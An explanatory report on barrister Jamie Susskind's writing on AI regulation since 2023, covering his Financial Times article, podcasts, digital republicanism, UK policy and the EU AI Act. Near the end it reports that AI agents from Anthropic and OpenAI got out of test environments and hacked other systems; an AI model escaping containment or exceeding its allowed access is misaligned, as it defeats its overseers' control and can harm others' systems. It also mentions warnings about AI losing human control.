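# Jamie Susskind's writing on AI regulation since 2023

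## Who is Jamie Susskind, and what has he published on AI regulation since 2023?

Jamie Susskind is an English barrister who writes about technology and political power. He is known as an author for *Future Politics* (2018) and *The Digital Republic* (2022), which are about the control that digital technology gives some people over others and the laws that might restrain it. Both books came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and generative AI came into wide use. Since then, his traceable public work on AI regulation consists of one newspaper article in 2023 and two podcast interviews in 2024, which draw mostly on his earlier thinking.

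### Career and clients

Susskind is a barrister at 11KBW, a set of chambers in London. His technology practice covers data protection, online safety and media law, with cases on deepfakes, age checks and algorithmic discrimination. According to 11KBW, he also argues commercial and employment disputes in the High Court, including "team move" cases, in which an employer goes to court after a group of staff leaves for a rival.

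Susskind calls for stronger regulation of technology companies in his writing, and regulators also pay him for legal work. He appeared for the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, against Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition based on photographs it collected from the internet. The Upper Tribunal gave its judgment in 2025, and the case was then heading to the Court of Appeal. He also advised Ofcom, the communications regulator, in its investigation of an online suicide forum.

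Susskind's appearance for a regulator in the Clearview case probably does little to explain his views on regulation. English barristers work under the "cab-rank rule", which generally stops them from refusing a case in their field because they dislike the client or the cause, so appearing for a regulator is poor evidence of what a barrister thinks. He had also argued for new regulators in print by 2022, three years before the Clearview judgment. He has spoken at Google and Microsoft as well as at universities.

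Susskind has held part-time academic posts alongside his legal work. He was a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, at the Berggruen Institute in California, and at Cambridge, where the Bennett School's profile places him at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Earlier he worked in politics, for employers including a US senator, a Labour leader and a former British prime minister, according to the Berkman Klein Center's page on him. He had rejoined Labour by September 2020, which is relevant to an interview four years later in which he compared Conservative and Labour approaches to AI.

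### Unaccountable power and digital republicanism

When Digital Trends asked Susskind for the central argument of *The Digital Republic*, he described the trouble with the tech industry as "the problem of unaccountable power, through a lack of proper governance", rather than a problem with individual bad actors or particular corporations. Unaccountable power here means the ability to shape other people's lives without having to answer to them.

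Susskind calls his remedy digital republicanism, the view that people are free only if no one, including a technology company, holds unchecked power over them. The term is unrelated to the US Republican Party. The Irish Times, in its review of *The Digital Republic* (2022), traced his sources to Greek and Roman thought, revolutionary France and America, and parliamentary Britain.

For example, a woman might sell furniture through an online marketplace where nearly all her customers find her. The company that runs it has always treated her well, but it could double her fees tomorrow, hide her listings or close her account without owing her a reason or an appeal. A republican would say she isn't free, because her living depends on the company's goodwill, although she would be free if freedom just meant that nobody interferes with you. She may well hesitate to criticise the company in public.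 She lacks a rule that the company cannot waive and someone independent to enforce it.

In the book, Susskind contrasts this view with several rivals. Digital libertarians want freedom from technology altogether, while digital paternalists want technology that protects people from the consequences of their own choices. The rival with the best answer to the furniture seller is what he calls digital confederalism, the view that people are freest when each can choose the system that suits them. If she dislikes the marketplace, she can move to another, which helps her if the other one has customers. But a republican would object, because the new company would hold the same powers over her as the old one.

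A company therefore cannot answer Susskind by pointing to its good behaviour. This is the theory's main strength, and also what a sceptic will resist. Regulation imposes immediate costs on firms and their users, and a sceptic can reasonably ask for evidence of harm before accepting them, whereas a republican is content to show that harm is possible and that nobody could stop it. A second difficulty is that regulators hold power too. Susskind at least partly answers this by proposing that representative groups of citizens make some major decisions. According to New Books Network's summary of *The Digital Republic*, the rest of his programme consists of new legal standards and public bodies, duties on platforms, new rights and regulators, and codes of conduct for people in the industry.

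### The journalism before 2023

Susskind wrote a New York Times opinion essay on chatbots and democracy, published on 4 December 2018, well before most people had used a chatbot. The security technologist Bruce Schneier recommended it on his blog. The publication date appears in the essay's web address, which a reader posted under Schneier's *Security Risks of Chatbots* (2018).

The bots of that year were crude. In a passage of the essay that readers of Schneier's blog copied out, Susskind describes asking Mitsuku, an award-winning chatbot, about the midterm elections. It replied that it had never heard of them. Most political bots could only repeat slogans, and he worried about how many there were. He cited an estimate that chatbots started 60 percent of the online chatter about a "caravan" of Central American migrants before the 2018 midterms, and another that they wrote around a fifth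 of all tweets about the 2016 presidential election. Susskind wrote that the impact of bots was what mattered, but these figures count messages and do not show that anyone changed their mind.

Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. *Three Easy Ways to Make AI Chatbots Safer*, in Scientific American, describes two stages of training. First, an algorithm practises predicting missing words until it learns, for example, that "It's cloudy today, it might" probably continues with "rain". It can then write text one word at a time. Next, human evaluators score its writing for qualities such as accuracy and relevance. The resulting chatbot can put the same point in many different ways and answer whoever replies, rather than repeating a fixed set of slogans.

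Susskind's 2018 essay called for mandatory identification, under which every chatbot would be on a public register, state at all times that it was a chatbot, and name the humans who owned and controlled it. He thought that a bill then before the US Senate, Dianne Feinstein's Bot Disclosure and Accountability Bill, went some way towards this. Under the bill, the Federal Trade Commission would have required social media platforms to make their users give "clear and conspicuous notice" of bots, and to act against breaches. As Susskind described the following year, the bill would also have banned candidates and parties from using bots that impersonate people in public communication, and stopped corporations, labour unions and political action committees from using bots to campaign for candidates. It did not become law.

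The duty to say "I am a chatbot" carries over best to language models, because it does not depend on how the bot works. California has had a version of it since 1 July 2019. The state's law defines a bot as an automated account whose posts are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person, which covers an account run by a language model as well as one run by a program that repeats slogans. But the law applies only where someone uses a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It also does not require platforms to look for undisclosed bots, which its sponsor, the state senator Robert Hertzberg, regretted while the bill was still under debate. Language models have also opened a gap that hardly mattered in 2018, because a person who has a model draft every post and then publishes them by hand is arguably not running a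 bot.

The register looks much harder to operate now. A political bot in 2018 was typically an account that somebody ran. A single language model may serve millions of people, and the company that trained it, the business that built a product on it and the user who typed the instruction could each be said to control it. If anyone can download a model and run it privately, a regulator may not know whom to register. Enforcement through social media platforms also doesn't cover conversations in a chatbot's own app, though this may be the smaller problem because people there usually know what they are talking to.

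In the United States, the naming rule in particular is open to objection under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. *Regulating Bot Speech*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, examines bot disclosure laws under that amendment and warns that enforcing them could unmask people who have chosen to speak anonymously. Susskind's proposal is more exposed to challenge than an ordinary disclosure law because unmasking speakers would be its purpose rather than a side effect.

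Two longer essays followed. In the first, dated 24 July 2019 on his Noema author page, Susskind asks how far digital systems should govern people's lives. He adapted it in part from *Future Politics*, and the full text is in the Berggruen Institute's *Weekend Roundup*. Much of it is hopeful. He would rather have his social security payments on time from a faceless system than late from "a friendly but incompetent official", and he thought public-spirited bots might improve political debate. He was concerned about who owns and controls such systems, how they engineer them, and what the law lets them do. In his view, algorithms that help decide who gets a loan, a job or a longer prison sentence are political, even when a private company writes them. He expected that companies and government agencies would have to report on them "voluntarily or otherwise".

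Susskind wrote that if even the best engineers cannot explain why a system reaches its decisions, there is a strong argument for keeping it out of public administration altogether. Large language models fit that description better than most of the software governments were using in 2019, so the argument, taken literally, would bar them from much official work. But he wrote this before they were in general use, so it would be a mistake to quote it as his view of them.

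The second essay, *Digital Technology Demands A New Political Philosophy*, appeared in Noema on 24 May 2022, shortly before *The Digital Republic* came out. Susskind wrote it in response to Elon Musk's bid for Twitter, and its subject is whether democratic principles should govern social media platforms. He opens with Mark Zuckerberg's decision in 2009 to let Facebook's users comment on new policies and vote on them if enough users commented. Facebook withdrew the votes in 2012. The story supports a republican argument, since the company could take away what it had given its users. The essay came out six months before ChatGPT, so it is background to his views on generative AI.

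### The record since 2023

Three items make up the confirmed record.

- Financial Times, spring 2023. Susskind's *We need a much more sophisticated debate about AI* is an opinion article on how to think about regulating AI, prompted by the British government's white paper of 29 March 2023 and an open letter of the same day. 11KBW's notice *Jamie Susskind wrote for the Financial Times on the future of AI* (2023) is from 5 April, so the article came out between those dates. Susskind places the open letter in "this week", which points to the earlier part of that span.
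- Panopticon Podcast, 15 March 2024. In this 32-minute episode from his own chambers, Susskind talks to Leo Davidson about the social impact of AI and the steps that governments had taken so far. Panopticon's *Listen (and win)* (2024) gives the setting: the British government had responded to the consultation on its white paper, and the EU had just passed its AI Act. The date comes from the episode's listing, *Regulation of AI (feat. Jamie Susskind)* (2024).
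- Herbert Smith Freehills, second half of 2024. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Public Law Podcast Episode 16* is an interview by Jasveer Randhawa about regulation and innovation, and about the use of AI in the public sector. The law firm's description compares "the previous Conservative approach" with what to expect from Labour, which puts the episode after the general election of 4 July 2024.

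No article by Susskind on AI regulation from 2023 or later has been found in The Guardian or the New York Times. The author profile from his literary agency, Peters Fraser + Dunlop, lists both among his outlets but gives no dates, and his 2018 New York Times essay would be enough to explain that paper's inclusion. 11KBW's list of his outlets includes The Times, Wired and the New Statesman, also without dates or titles, so there may be a further piece in one of those.

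Two other items could be mistaken for his work since 2023. The Financial Times recording *Liberty and morality in the AI era* is an undated panel from the paper's weekend festival. It credits him with only one book, *Future Politics*, which suggests that it took place before his second came out in 2022. The Spectator praised "Susskind's timely book" on AI in March 2025, but that book is by his father, Richard Susskind, who has written about technology and the law for decades. Jamie Susskind's two contributions from 2024 are both spoken interviews, so the Financial Times article is the only confirmed piece from these years that he wrote himself.

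## What did his 2023 Financial Times article say about Britain's approach?

In his Financial Times article, Susskind criticised the British government for treating AI mainly as a source of economic growth, then looked for ideas that both sides of the argument over regulation could accept. The article centred on the government's white paper on regulation and an open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, both made public on 29 March 2023.

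### The open letter and the white paper

The open letter was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. It is dated 22 March, but the press covered it a week later, when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported on it and the white paper in the same article. The signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

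They asked all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. Other work on AI could continue. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, wrote that the main reason for the pause was to give societies time to adapt.

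The signatories also wanted changes that would outlast any pause, including new AI regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and liability for the harm AI causes. They wrote that decisions about building such systems "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". This is close to Susskind's concern about unaccountable power, and someone could agree with it and still think the pause a bad idea.

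The white paper, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), contains five principles for AI in every part of the economy:

- Safety, security and robustness. Systems should work safely and reliably throughout their life.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability. People whom a system affects should be able to learn enough about it to enforce their rights.
- Fairness. Systems should not discriminate unfairly, undermine legal rights or create unfair market outcomes.
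- Accountability and governance. It should be clear who is responsible for a system at each stage.
- Contestability and redress. Where appropriate, people should be able to challenge a harmful decision.

The principles had no legal force of their own. Existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner for personal data and the Financial Conduct Authority for finance, would apply them using the powers they already had. The government planned no new AI regulator, although a central team would look for risks that no existing regulator covered. The government expected to give regulators a legal duty to have due regard to the principles "when parliamentary time allows", but would drop that plan if regulators were managing without the duty.

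One of the government's examples was a fictional company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, which uses AI to shortlist job applicants. Under the plan, ministers would encourage the regulators for equality, data protection and employment agencies to issue joint guidance on checking for bias and handling complaints. That would help the company, but a rejected applicant who suspected discrimination would gain much less, because the approach would "not create new rights or new routes to redress at this stage".

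British equality law already moves the burden of proof to the other side once a claimant produces facts that point to discrimination. But an applicant who cannot see how a system works may struggle to produce those facts. In a podcast interview published that April, Democracy Paradox's *Jamie Susskind Explains How to Use Republican Ideals to Govern Technology* (2023), Susskind argued that a credible allegation should be enough to make the company show that its system obeys the law. He thought a company should never be able to defeat a claim by saying its system was too opaque to explain.

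### What Susskind argued

Susskind wrote that the public debate seemed to be happening in "two alternate realities". In the first, AI was a remarkable but possibly dangerous advance that called for careful new forms of governance. In the second, Britain's main aim was to "turbocharge innovation". He complained that the white paper had a lot about growth and little about existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. He joked that "you can't spell 'laissez-faire' without 'AI'".

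Susskind's description was mostly fair. The UK government did mention existential risk, in a box about risk assessment, but only as an example of the "high impact but low probability" risks that its central team would monitor. He was less careful in quoting the government. He reported a warning against "unnecessary burdens that could stifle innovation", but those words come from a passage about keeping British rules compatible with other countries' rules. This matters little, since the minister's foreword makes the same case against early legislation in slightly different words.

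Susskind's harshest judgement was that, "if the open letter is taken at face value", the government's approach is "not just wrong, but irresponsible". The letter's premise was that laboratories were in an out-of-control race to build systems that nobody could understand or reliably control. Anyone who accepts that premise can hardly be content with the white paper's five unenforceable principles and monitoring team, but someone who doubts it can still defend them. Susskind did not go on to say that the letter was right. He wrote that "reasonable people who know their onions" hold both views, and he called their disagreement an abiding political one. Citing the article as support for the letter or for a pause would therefore be a mistake.

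His other comments that spring suggest, if anything, that he did not favour a pause. When the host of Democracy Paradox asked him whether proper regulation meant putting the brakes on some uses of AI, he replied, "I don't want to do that," because he was excited about the benefits and did not want to hold them back unnecessarily. He was more worried that governments and legislatures lacking money, knowledge and political will would produce slow, politicised laws that suited the industry. The question was about existing uses of AI rather than the training of new models, so his answer is only indirect evidence of his view of the letter.

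The article then proposes "four ways of thinking about AI" that both sides should accept. The Living Library, a website that collects writing on governance, reprinted the opening of the article, which includes only the first of the four. The first is that people should usually avoid debating regulation in terms of a particular crisis, technology, person or company. Susskind's examples were Cambridge Analytica (the political consultancy at the centre of a scandal over Facebook users' data), GPT-4, Musk and Meta. Each brings its own problems and passions, and he wanted rules general enough to survive "the next big thing".

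This advice is a stronger criticism of the letter than of the white paper. The letter's signatories, of whom Musk was one of the best known, defined their pause by reference to GPT-4. The government had chosen to regulate the uses of AI rather than particular technologies. Its principles could therefore apply to systems not yet invented, though that did not ensure that anyone would enforce them. Ministers could have accepted Susskind's first point without changing their policy.

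There is also the practical objection that legislators are busy, and a scandal is often what persuades them to act. A campaigner who refuses to mention the latest one may fail to win votes for even an excellent draft law. Susskind's "usually" allows for some exceptions, and a campaigner could use a scandal to win attention for a law without writing the law around it.

### The case for waiting, and a reply from Oxford

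The UK government had a serious case for not legislating at once. Researchers did not agree on how the newest models worked, what they could do or what risks they posed, so a law written in 2023 might have regulated the wrong things. The risk also depended on how a model was used. A chatbot is much less dangerous when it summarises a long article than when it gives medical advice, and a medical regulator is better placed than a general AI regulator to judge the medical use. If a serious gap in regulation appeared, Parliament could pass a targeted law.

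Industry strongly supported starting without legislation, but some businesses and regulators told the government that principles without legal force might not work. The plan depended on regulators to apply the principles, yet some regulators worried that they had no legal basis even to consider them.

The plan was weakest on large language models. Ministers accepted that these were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit, and that a defect in one model could quickly affect every product built on it. But they thought specific action would be "premature" because they feared it would stifle innovation. They did raise the possibility of making companies report models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, so that the government would at least have known who was building them.

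Roberts and Floridi (2023), two researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied within a week in *AI regulation in the UK*. They saw merit in leaving AI to the regulators of each sector, because they thought it would make little sense for one body to check a medical device and another to check the software inside it. But they objected that the government was giving regulators more to do without new powers, while it was weakening data protection rules and had severely delayed new powers for the competition regulator. They added that language models are used across sectors, and that individual regulators might be ill-equipped to deal with the models' effects on competition, disinformation and cybersecurity.

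Roberts and Floridi wanted the government to put the five principles into law immediately, and saw "no justifiable reason" for delay. While Parliament legislated, they wanted regulators to explain how existing law applied to language models. They also thought the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which the main digital regulators work together, should consider whether the models needed their own rules.

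The government already expected to create a legal duty of some kind, so their first proposal differed from its plans mainly in timing. The duty would have told every regulator to consider fairness and safety within its own remit, but if no regulator was responsible for the company that trains a model, it wouldn't have made one responsible. The second proposal, to look for gaps that no single regulator could fill, dealt with this better, and British policy moved towards it over the following year.

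### From the white paper to Labour's promise

The Conservative government answered its critics on 6 February 2024 in its consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). By then it had held an international summit on AI safety and set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. The government now accepted that every country would "ultimately" need some mandatory measures, and it argued for binding requirements on the small number of companies developing the most capable general-purpose systems. Ten months earlier, it had thought specific action on such models premature.

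The response still set no date for legislation. Ministers wrote that they would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do", and in the meantime relied on existing regulators and voluntary commitments by the companies. They offered regulators £10 million to build expertise and asked some of them to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. The law firm White & Case, in its *AI Watch*, concluded from the white paper and the response that Britain did not intend to pass a general AI law in the near future.

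The UK government also reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic supported its approach. Their support is weak evidence for or against it, since companies can support a policy because it is sensible or because it requires little of them.

Labour won the general election of July 2024 after promising in its manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. The Conservatives had made a similar case for regulation in February but had not committed to acting on it. The new government repeated Labour's aim in the King's Speech later in July but did not announce an AI bill.

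Susskind discussed the two parties' approaches in his 2024 podcast interview with the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The firm's description of the episode does not include his verdict on either party, and his Labour membership is not a reliable guide to it. The description does include two unattributed remarks, probably by Susskind, since he was the guest. He says that regulating AI will be "conceptually" quite different from what came before, and that AI is not ungovernable, though the concepts people have used to govern executive power may no longer be adequate.

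If the remarks are his, they continue a theme of the Financial Times article, which opens with the claim that "twentieth-century ways of thinking" will not help with AI. They also suggest doubt about British policy under both parties, because a government that leaves AI to existing regulators relies on existing legal ideas being adequate. But the second remark is about executive power, so it applies most directly to the state's use of AI.

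Others rejected the choice between growth and regulation. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a joint position paper published by the Tony Blair Institute in September 2024, argued that well-designed regulation could speed up the adoption of AI by increasing public trust and encouraging investment in digital infrastructure. The white paper had made a similar point about trust. If this is right, Susskind's two realities were closer than he made them sound, and the real disagreement was over whether trust requires enforceable rules.

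In June 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed Labour's bill by at least a year while they planned a broader one that would also deal with AI companies' use of copyrighted material.

### The dispute over a bill in 2026

By autumn 2026 Britain still had no dedicated AI law. A parliamentary committee called for one in September. Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, had indicated that international principles should come first (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*).

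Burnham had set out his plan on 30 November in a Prime Minister's Office statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. He warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and will use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

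There are some good reasons for this order. Most of the companies that train the strongest models are American or Chinese, and a British law might do little about a model trained abroad beyond controlling its sale in Britain. If other countries did not match the law, companies might also offer their products elsewhere first. But international agreements take years, and a British court cannot enforce a statement of principles against a company. Britain could probably also negotiate agreements and pass its own law at the same time, especially as a government had already argued for binding rules in February 2024.

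Susskind complained in 2023 that the government had little to say about existential risk. That is no longer true, because Britain now has a state body that tests advanced models and a prime minister who warns about losing control of AI. His complaint about "the lightest of regulatory touches" still largely applies. Data protection, equality and other general laws bind AI companies in Britain, as they did in 2023, but Parliament has not passed the dedicated AI law that the committee wants.

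Susskind has made no traceable public comment on Burnham's plan, but his 2023 argument is more uncomfortable for the government now. The argument depended on taking the open letter at face value, and ministers in 2023 could answer that they did not. That answer is harder for a prime minister who has given a similar warning himself.

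## Why does he prefer binding law to voluntary commitments, and where does the EU AI Act fit?

Susskind prefers binding law because a company that sets its own limits can also remove them. He made this argument in *The Digital Republic* and in interviews in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. He does not appear to have given a verdict on the EU AI Act, but it resembles some of what he proposed. The Act's history is also a test of his advice that rules should be general enough to still apply to the next technology.

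### The argument

In outline, the argument runs:

1. Companies that write the code people depend on have power over those people.
2. Nobody should have to live under power that its holder does not answer for.
3. A company that regulates itself answers to nobody, because it can change or drop its own rules.
4. So the limits must come from law, and someone outside the company must enforce them.

Susskind argues that code is a kind of power by comparing it with ordinary rules. He told Democracy Paradox in 2023 that a library fines people who return a book late, but a rented film disappears from the customer's device when the rental ends. He borrowed an image from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, in which an ordinary law is like a door marked "Do Not Enter" and code is like a locked door. In Mishcon de Reya's *In conversation with Jamie Susskind* (2022), he concluded that software engineers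 are becoming "social engineers".

The comparison with a locked door fits a chatbot less well, because developers train a language model towards certain answers rather than writing each rule, and users can sometimes get around its restrictions through what they type. But the company still decides what the chatbot should refuse to discuss, and can change that overnight for everyone who uses it.

In Bristol Ideas' *Jamie Susskind In conversation with Andrew Kelly* (2022), Susskind called self-regulation a "nonstarter" where it means trusting the industry to get on with it. One reason was that he thought companies in a competitive market do as little optional good as their commercial aims allow. He also objected to voluntary schemes that work. He saw Facebook's Oversight Board, a partly independent body that can overturn the company's content decisions, as a positive step in one way, but it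 exists because Facebook's leaders chose to create it, and other companies have chosen not to have one.

Technology companies sometimes respond to calls for binding law by saying that doctors and lawyers regulate themselves. Susskind, a barrister, thinks this comparison supports his case, because his regulator, though largely run by lawyers, can fine or disbar him. He would welcome that kind of self-regulation for people who design algorithms that decide who gets a job or a mortgage.

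He doesn't think users can protect themselves either. Almost nobody reads terms and conditions, and nobody can renegotiate them, so clicking "I agree" mostly confirms the company's power. He wants the law to treat powerful technology companies in a similar way to doctors, who owe their patients a duty of care whatever their contracts contain.

The argument is weaker where a promise has some legal force. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives consumers about its own practices, so breaking a published promise may have legal consequences. But the company wrote the promise and can usually withdraw it openly, which leaves it more discretion than a republican would accept.

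Susskind is also wary of the state. He told Bristol Ideas that the last thing he wanted was regulation that only moved unaccountable power from corporations to governments. Su-ming Khoo, a sociologist at the University of Galway who reviewed the book, found him "oddly ambivalent" about public intervention, but that ambivalence follows from his theory.

### Voluntary commitments since 2023

Susskind was already asking for more than voluntary commitments in 2022, when RNZ's *Bringing the internet under control, what needs to be done* contrasted his view with the Christchurch Call, a voluntary agreement between governments and technology companies to deal with violent extremism online. AI companies have since made voluntary commitments of their own.

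At Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing their most advanced models before and after release, though no law required them to. Politico reported in April 2024 that several of the companies had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute access to models before release. But by the end of that year, the institute had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their public release.

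Rishi Sunak, who hosted the summit as prime minister, now treats such cooperation as a reason not to regulate. He told Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, that companies like OpenAI were "working really well" with the security researchers in London who tested their models.

Companies in a fierce race did hand over their models for testing, though some were slow, which counts somewhat against Susskind's expectation that commercial aims will crowd out optional good behaviour. But a company that volunteers for one test can decline the next, and the institute had no power to stop a release whatever it found, so Susskind would still want a law.

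Some companies went further in autumn 2026. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A laboratory would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

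The proposal is too new to have a track record. The difficulty, on Susskind's view, is that somebody has to choose the measure, judge the safeguards and act against a laboratory that goes ahead anyway. If the laboratories do all this themselves, they are marking their own homework, as he said of companies' ethics panels in 2022. A legislature could instead adopt an agreed limit and have a regulator enforce it. The legislature would probably write a better law after watching the companies argue about the measurements in public.

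### What he would put in place

Most of Susskind's proposals from 2022 copy arrangements that other industries already have:

- Standards. The law sets a result, the company works out how to achieve it, and a regulator decides whether the company's systems are adequate.
- Certification. Some products need testing and approval before they go on sale. Cohen, in *Bringing the Internet under control*, compared this with the way the US Food and Drug Administration clears medicines.
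- Inspection. Regulators audit algorithms much as they inspect factories.
- Professional duties. Senior people in the industry owe personal duties, such as acting with integrity, as lawyers and pharmacists do.
- Rights to contest. People and regulators can challenge algorithms that distribute jobs, loans or housing.
- Broader competition law. Regulators who review a merger consider media diversity and political power as well as prices.

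He wanted standards as well as individual rights because some harms are collective. If several social media platforms together damaged democratic debate, no single user could easily show a court what they had lost.

Susskind would also involve the public through "deliberative mini-publics", which work rather like juries. Between five and 500 citizens would spend from a weekend to six months on one issue, with good information and rules that give everyone a say. He cited Ireland's use of such a panel on abortion, and suggested one for a large technology merger. The panels would supplement Parliament.

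Reviewers doubted the book's case for citizen panels most. Cohen looked at his fellow subway passengers and could not imagine them working out a policy for taxing data processing. In a Guardian review extracted on Book Marks, Charles Arthur objected that once a panel has finished, politicians still have to choose between doing nothing, legislating and regulating. Arthur is right, but the politicians would at least know what a group of informed citizens thought. Cohen's example is also unusually technical, and panels seem better suited to questions of value.

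None of Susskind's examples is a chatbot company, but his proposals might apply to one in the following way. Suppose a company wants to sell a chatbot that advises people in debt. The law requires it to have adequate systems for preventing harmful advice. Before the launch, a regulator runs thousands of test conversations, changing only the customer's name or dialect, to see whether some groups get worse advice. If the chatbot passes, the company gets a certificate.

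An executive who later releases an update that she knows fails those tests could lose the right to work in the industry. A customer who loses his home after following bad advice can bring a claim. If the claim is credible, the company must show that its system met the standard. A panel of a hundred citizens might consider whether a chatbot should ever recommend bankruptcy without a human adviser.

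Certification would be the hard part because companies update their chatbots often, and this one may rent its language model from another company that also makes changes. A certificate for the March version might mean little by June, but testing every update would be slow and expensive. Professional duties would last longer. Susskind told Bristol Ideas that a duty to act with integrity applies equally to technologies nobody has heard of yet.

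He repeated many of these proposals to Democracy Paradox in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. He clearly meant them to cover AI, but he mentioned a large language model only as an example of bias, recalling that an earlier system would complete "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "nurse". He has not explained in any traceable source how the proposals would apply to generative AI.

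### How the EU AI Act works

The 11KBW podcast by Davidson and Susskind (2024) came out two days after the European Parliament approved the AI Act. According to the episode's description, existing legal tools are "struggling to keep up" with AI, and Susskind analyses the steps taken so far. The description does not give his opinion of the Act.

His 2022 remarks explain why he might care about a European law. He told Mishcon de Reya that China and the United States would not agree on rules for AI or social media in his lifetime, and that waiting for them would leave the industry under-governed. But companies around the world had begun to follow the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A large market can therefore spread its rules without a treaty. This is also an argument against Britain's current preference for settling international principles first.

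The AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, and most of its duties depend on what a system is for. It bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring. Companies that supply AI for high-risk uses, such as recruitment or border control, must manage the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Some chatbots and deepfakes need labels. Lilian Edwards, a scholar of internet law, pointed out in Solicitors Journal's *SJ Interview* that social media, algorithmic advertising and search fall outside the Act's mandatory rules. Social media was one of the main subjects of Susskind's *The Digital Republic*.

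The Act sets separate duties for companies that make general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. These companies must document their models, give information to businesses that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

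The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate the models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. A company cannot end such an investigation by withdrawing its consent, but the Commission may not win, since some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers these tests.

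The Act includes several measures Susskind wanted, including checks before sale and a regulator that can impose real penalties. It does not place professional duties on individual executives or give citizens' panels a role. According to the law firm CMS, some of the Act's rules took effect in Northern Ireland on 10 November 2026 under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement that keeps some EU law in force there.

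### The postponed rules

The EU has already delayed much of the Act. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 24 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It came into force three days later, shortly before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. These rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products such as lifts and toys, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*.

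Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the official reason was to give companies the technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply. The amendments also strengthened parts of the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. New bans that took effect on 2 December 2026 cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

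The delay is awkward for Susskind, who objects to self-regulation because companies can drop their own rules. Legislators can also drop rules, and here they postponed the Act's high-risk rules, which had never applied. Those rules will not protect a job applicant in Lyon whom a recruitment system rejects in early 2027. Susskind could fairly answer that the EU changed its law in public, through elected representatives, and that no company could have done so alone. The delay is also roughly the kind of slow lawmaking he warned about in 2023.

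### Did the Act outlast the next technology?

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act seemed likely to survive "the next big thing", which Susskind later wrote in the Financial Times that regulation should do. Peter Brown of the European Parliament said in the Technology Policy Institute's *AI and Tech in Europe with European Parliament’s Peter Brown* that the draft used technology-neutral definitions and based its rules on how people deploy AI.

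ChatGPT's arrival surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). By January 2023, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

The draft Act had assumed that each AI system has a specific purpose, such as recruitment, but a language model can write a poem for one customer and rank job applicants for the next. Rules based on use could place few duties on the company that trained the model and many on a small business that used it for recruitment, even though the business would know little about how it worked. Legislators therefore added the separate duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser who worked on the Act, said in a Hogan Lovells interview that Parliament wanted the law to cover everyone from developer to user.

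Susskind's principle holds up fairly well here. The Act's basic structure of bans and high-risk uses remained in place after ChatGPT's release, and legislators could add to it without starting again. But nobody drafting a general rule can be sure which of its assumptions the next technology will prove wrong. The added provisions may become outdated faster than the original ones, because developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power. The Commission can adjust the computing threshold, but it will have to do so repeatedly.

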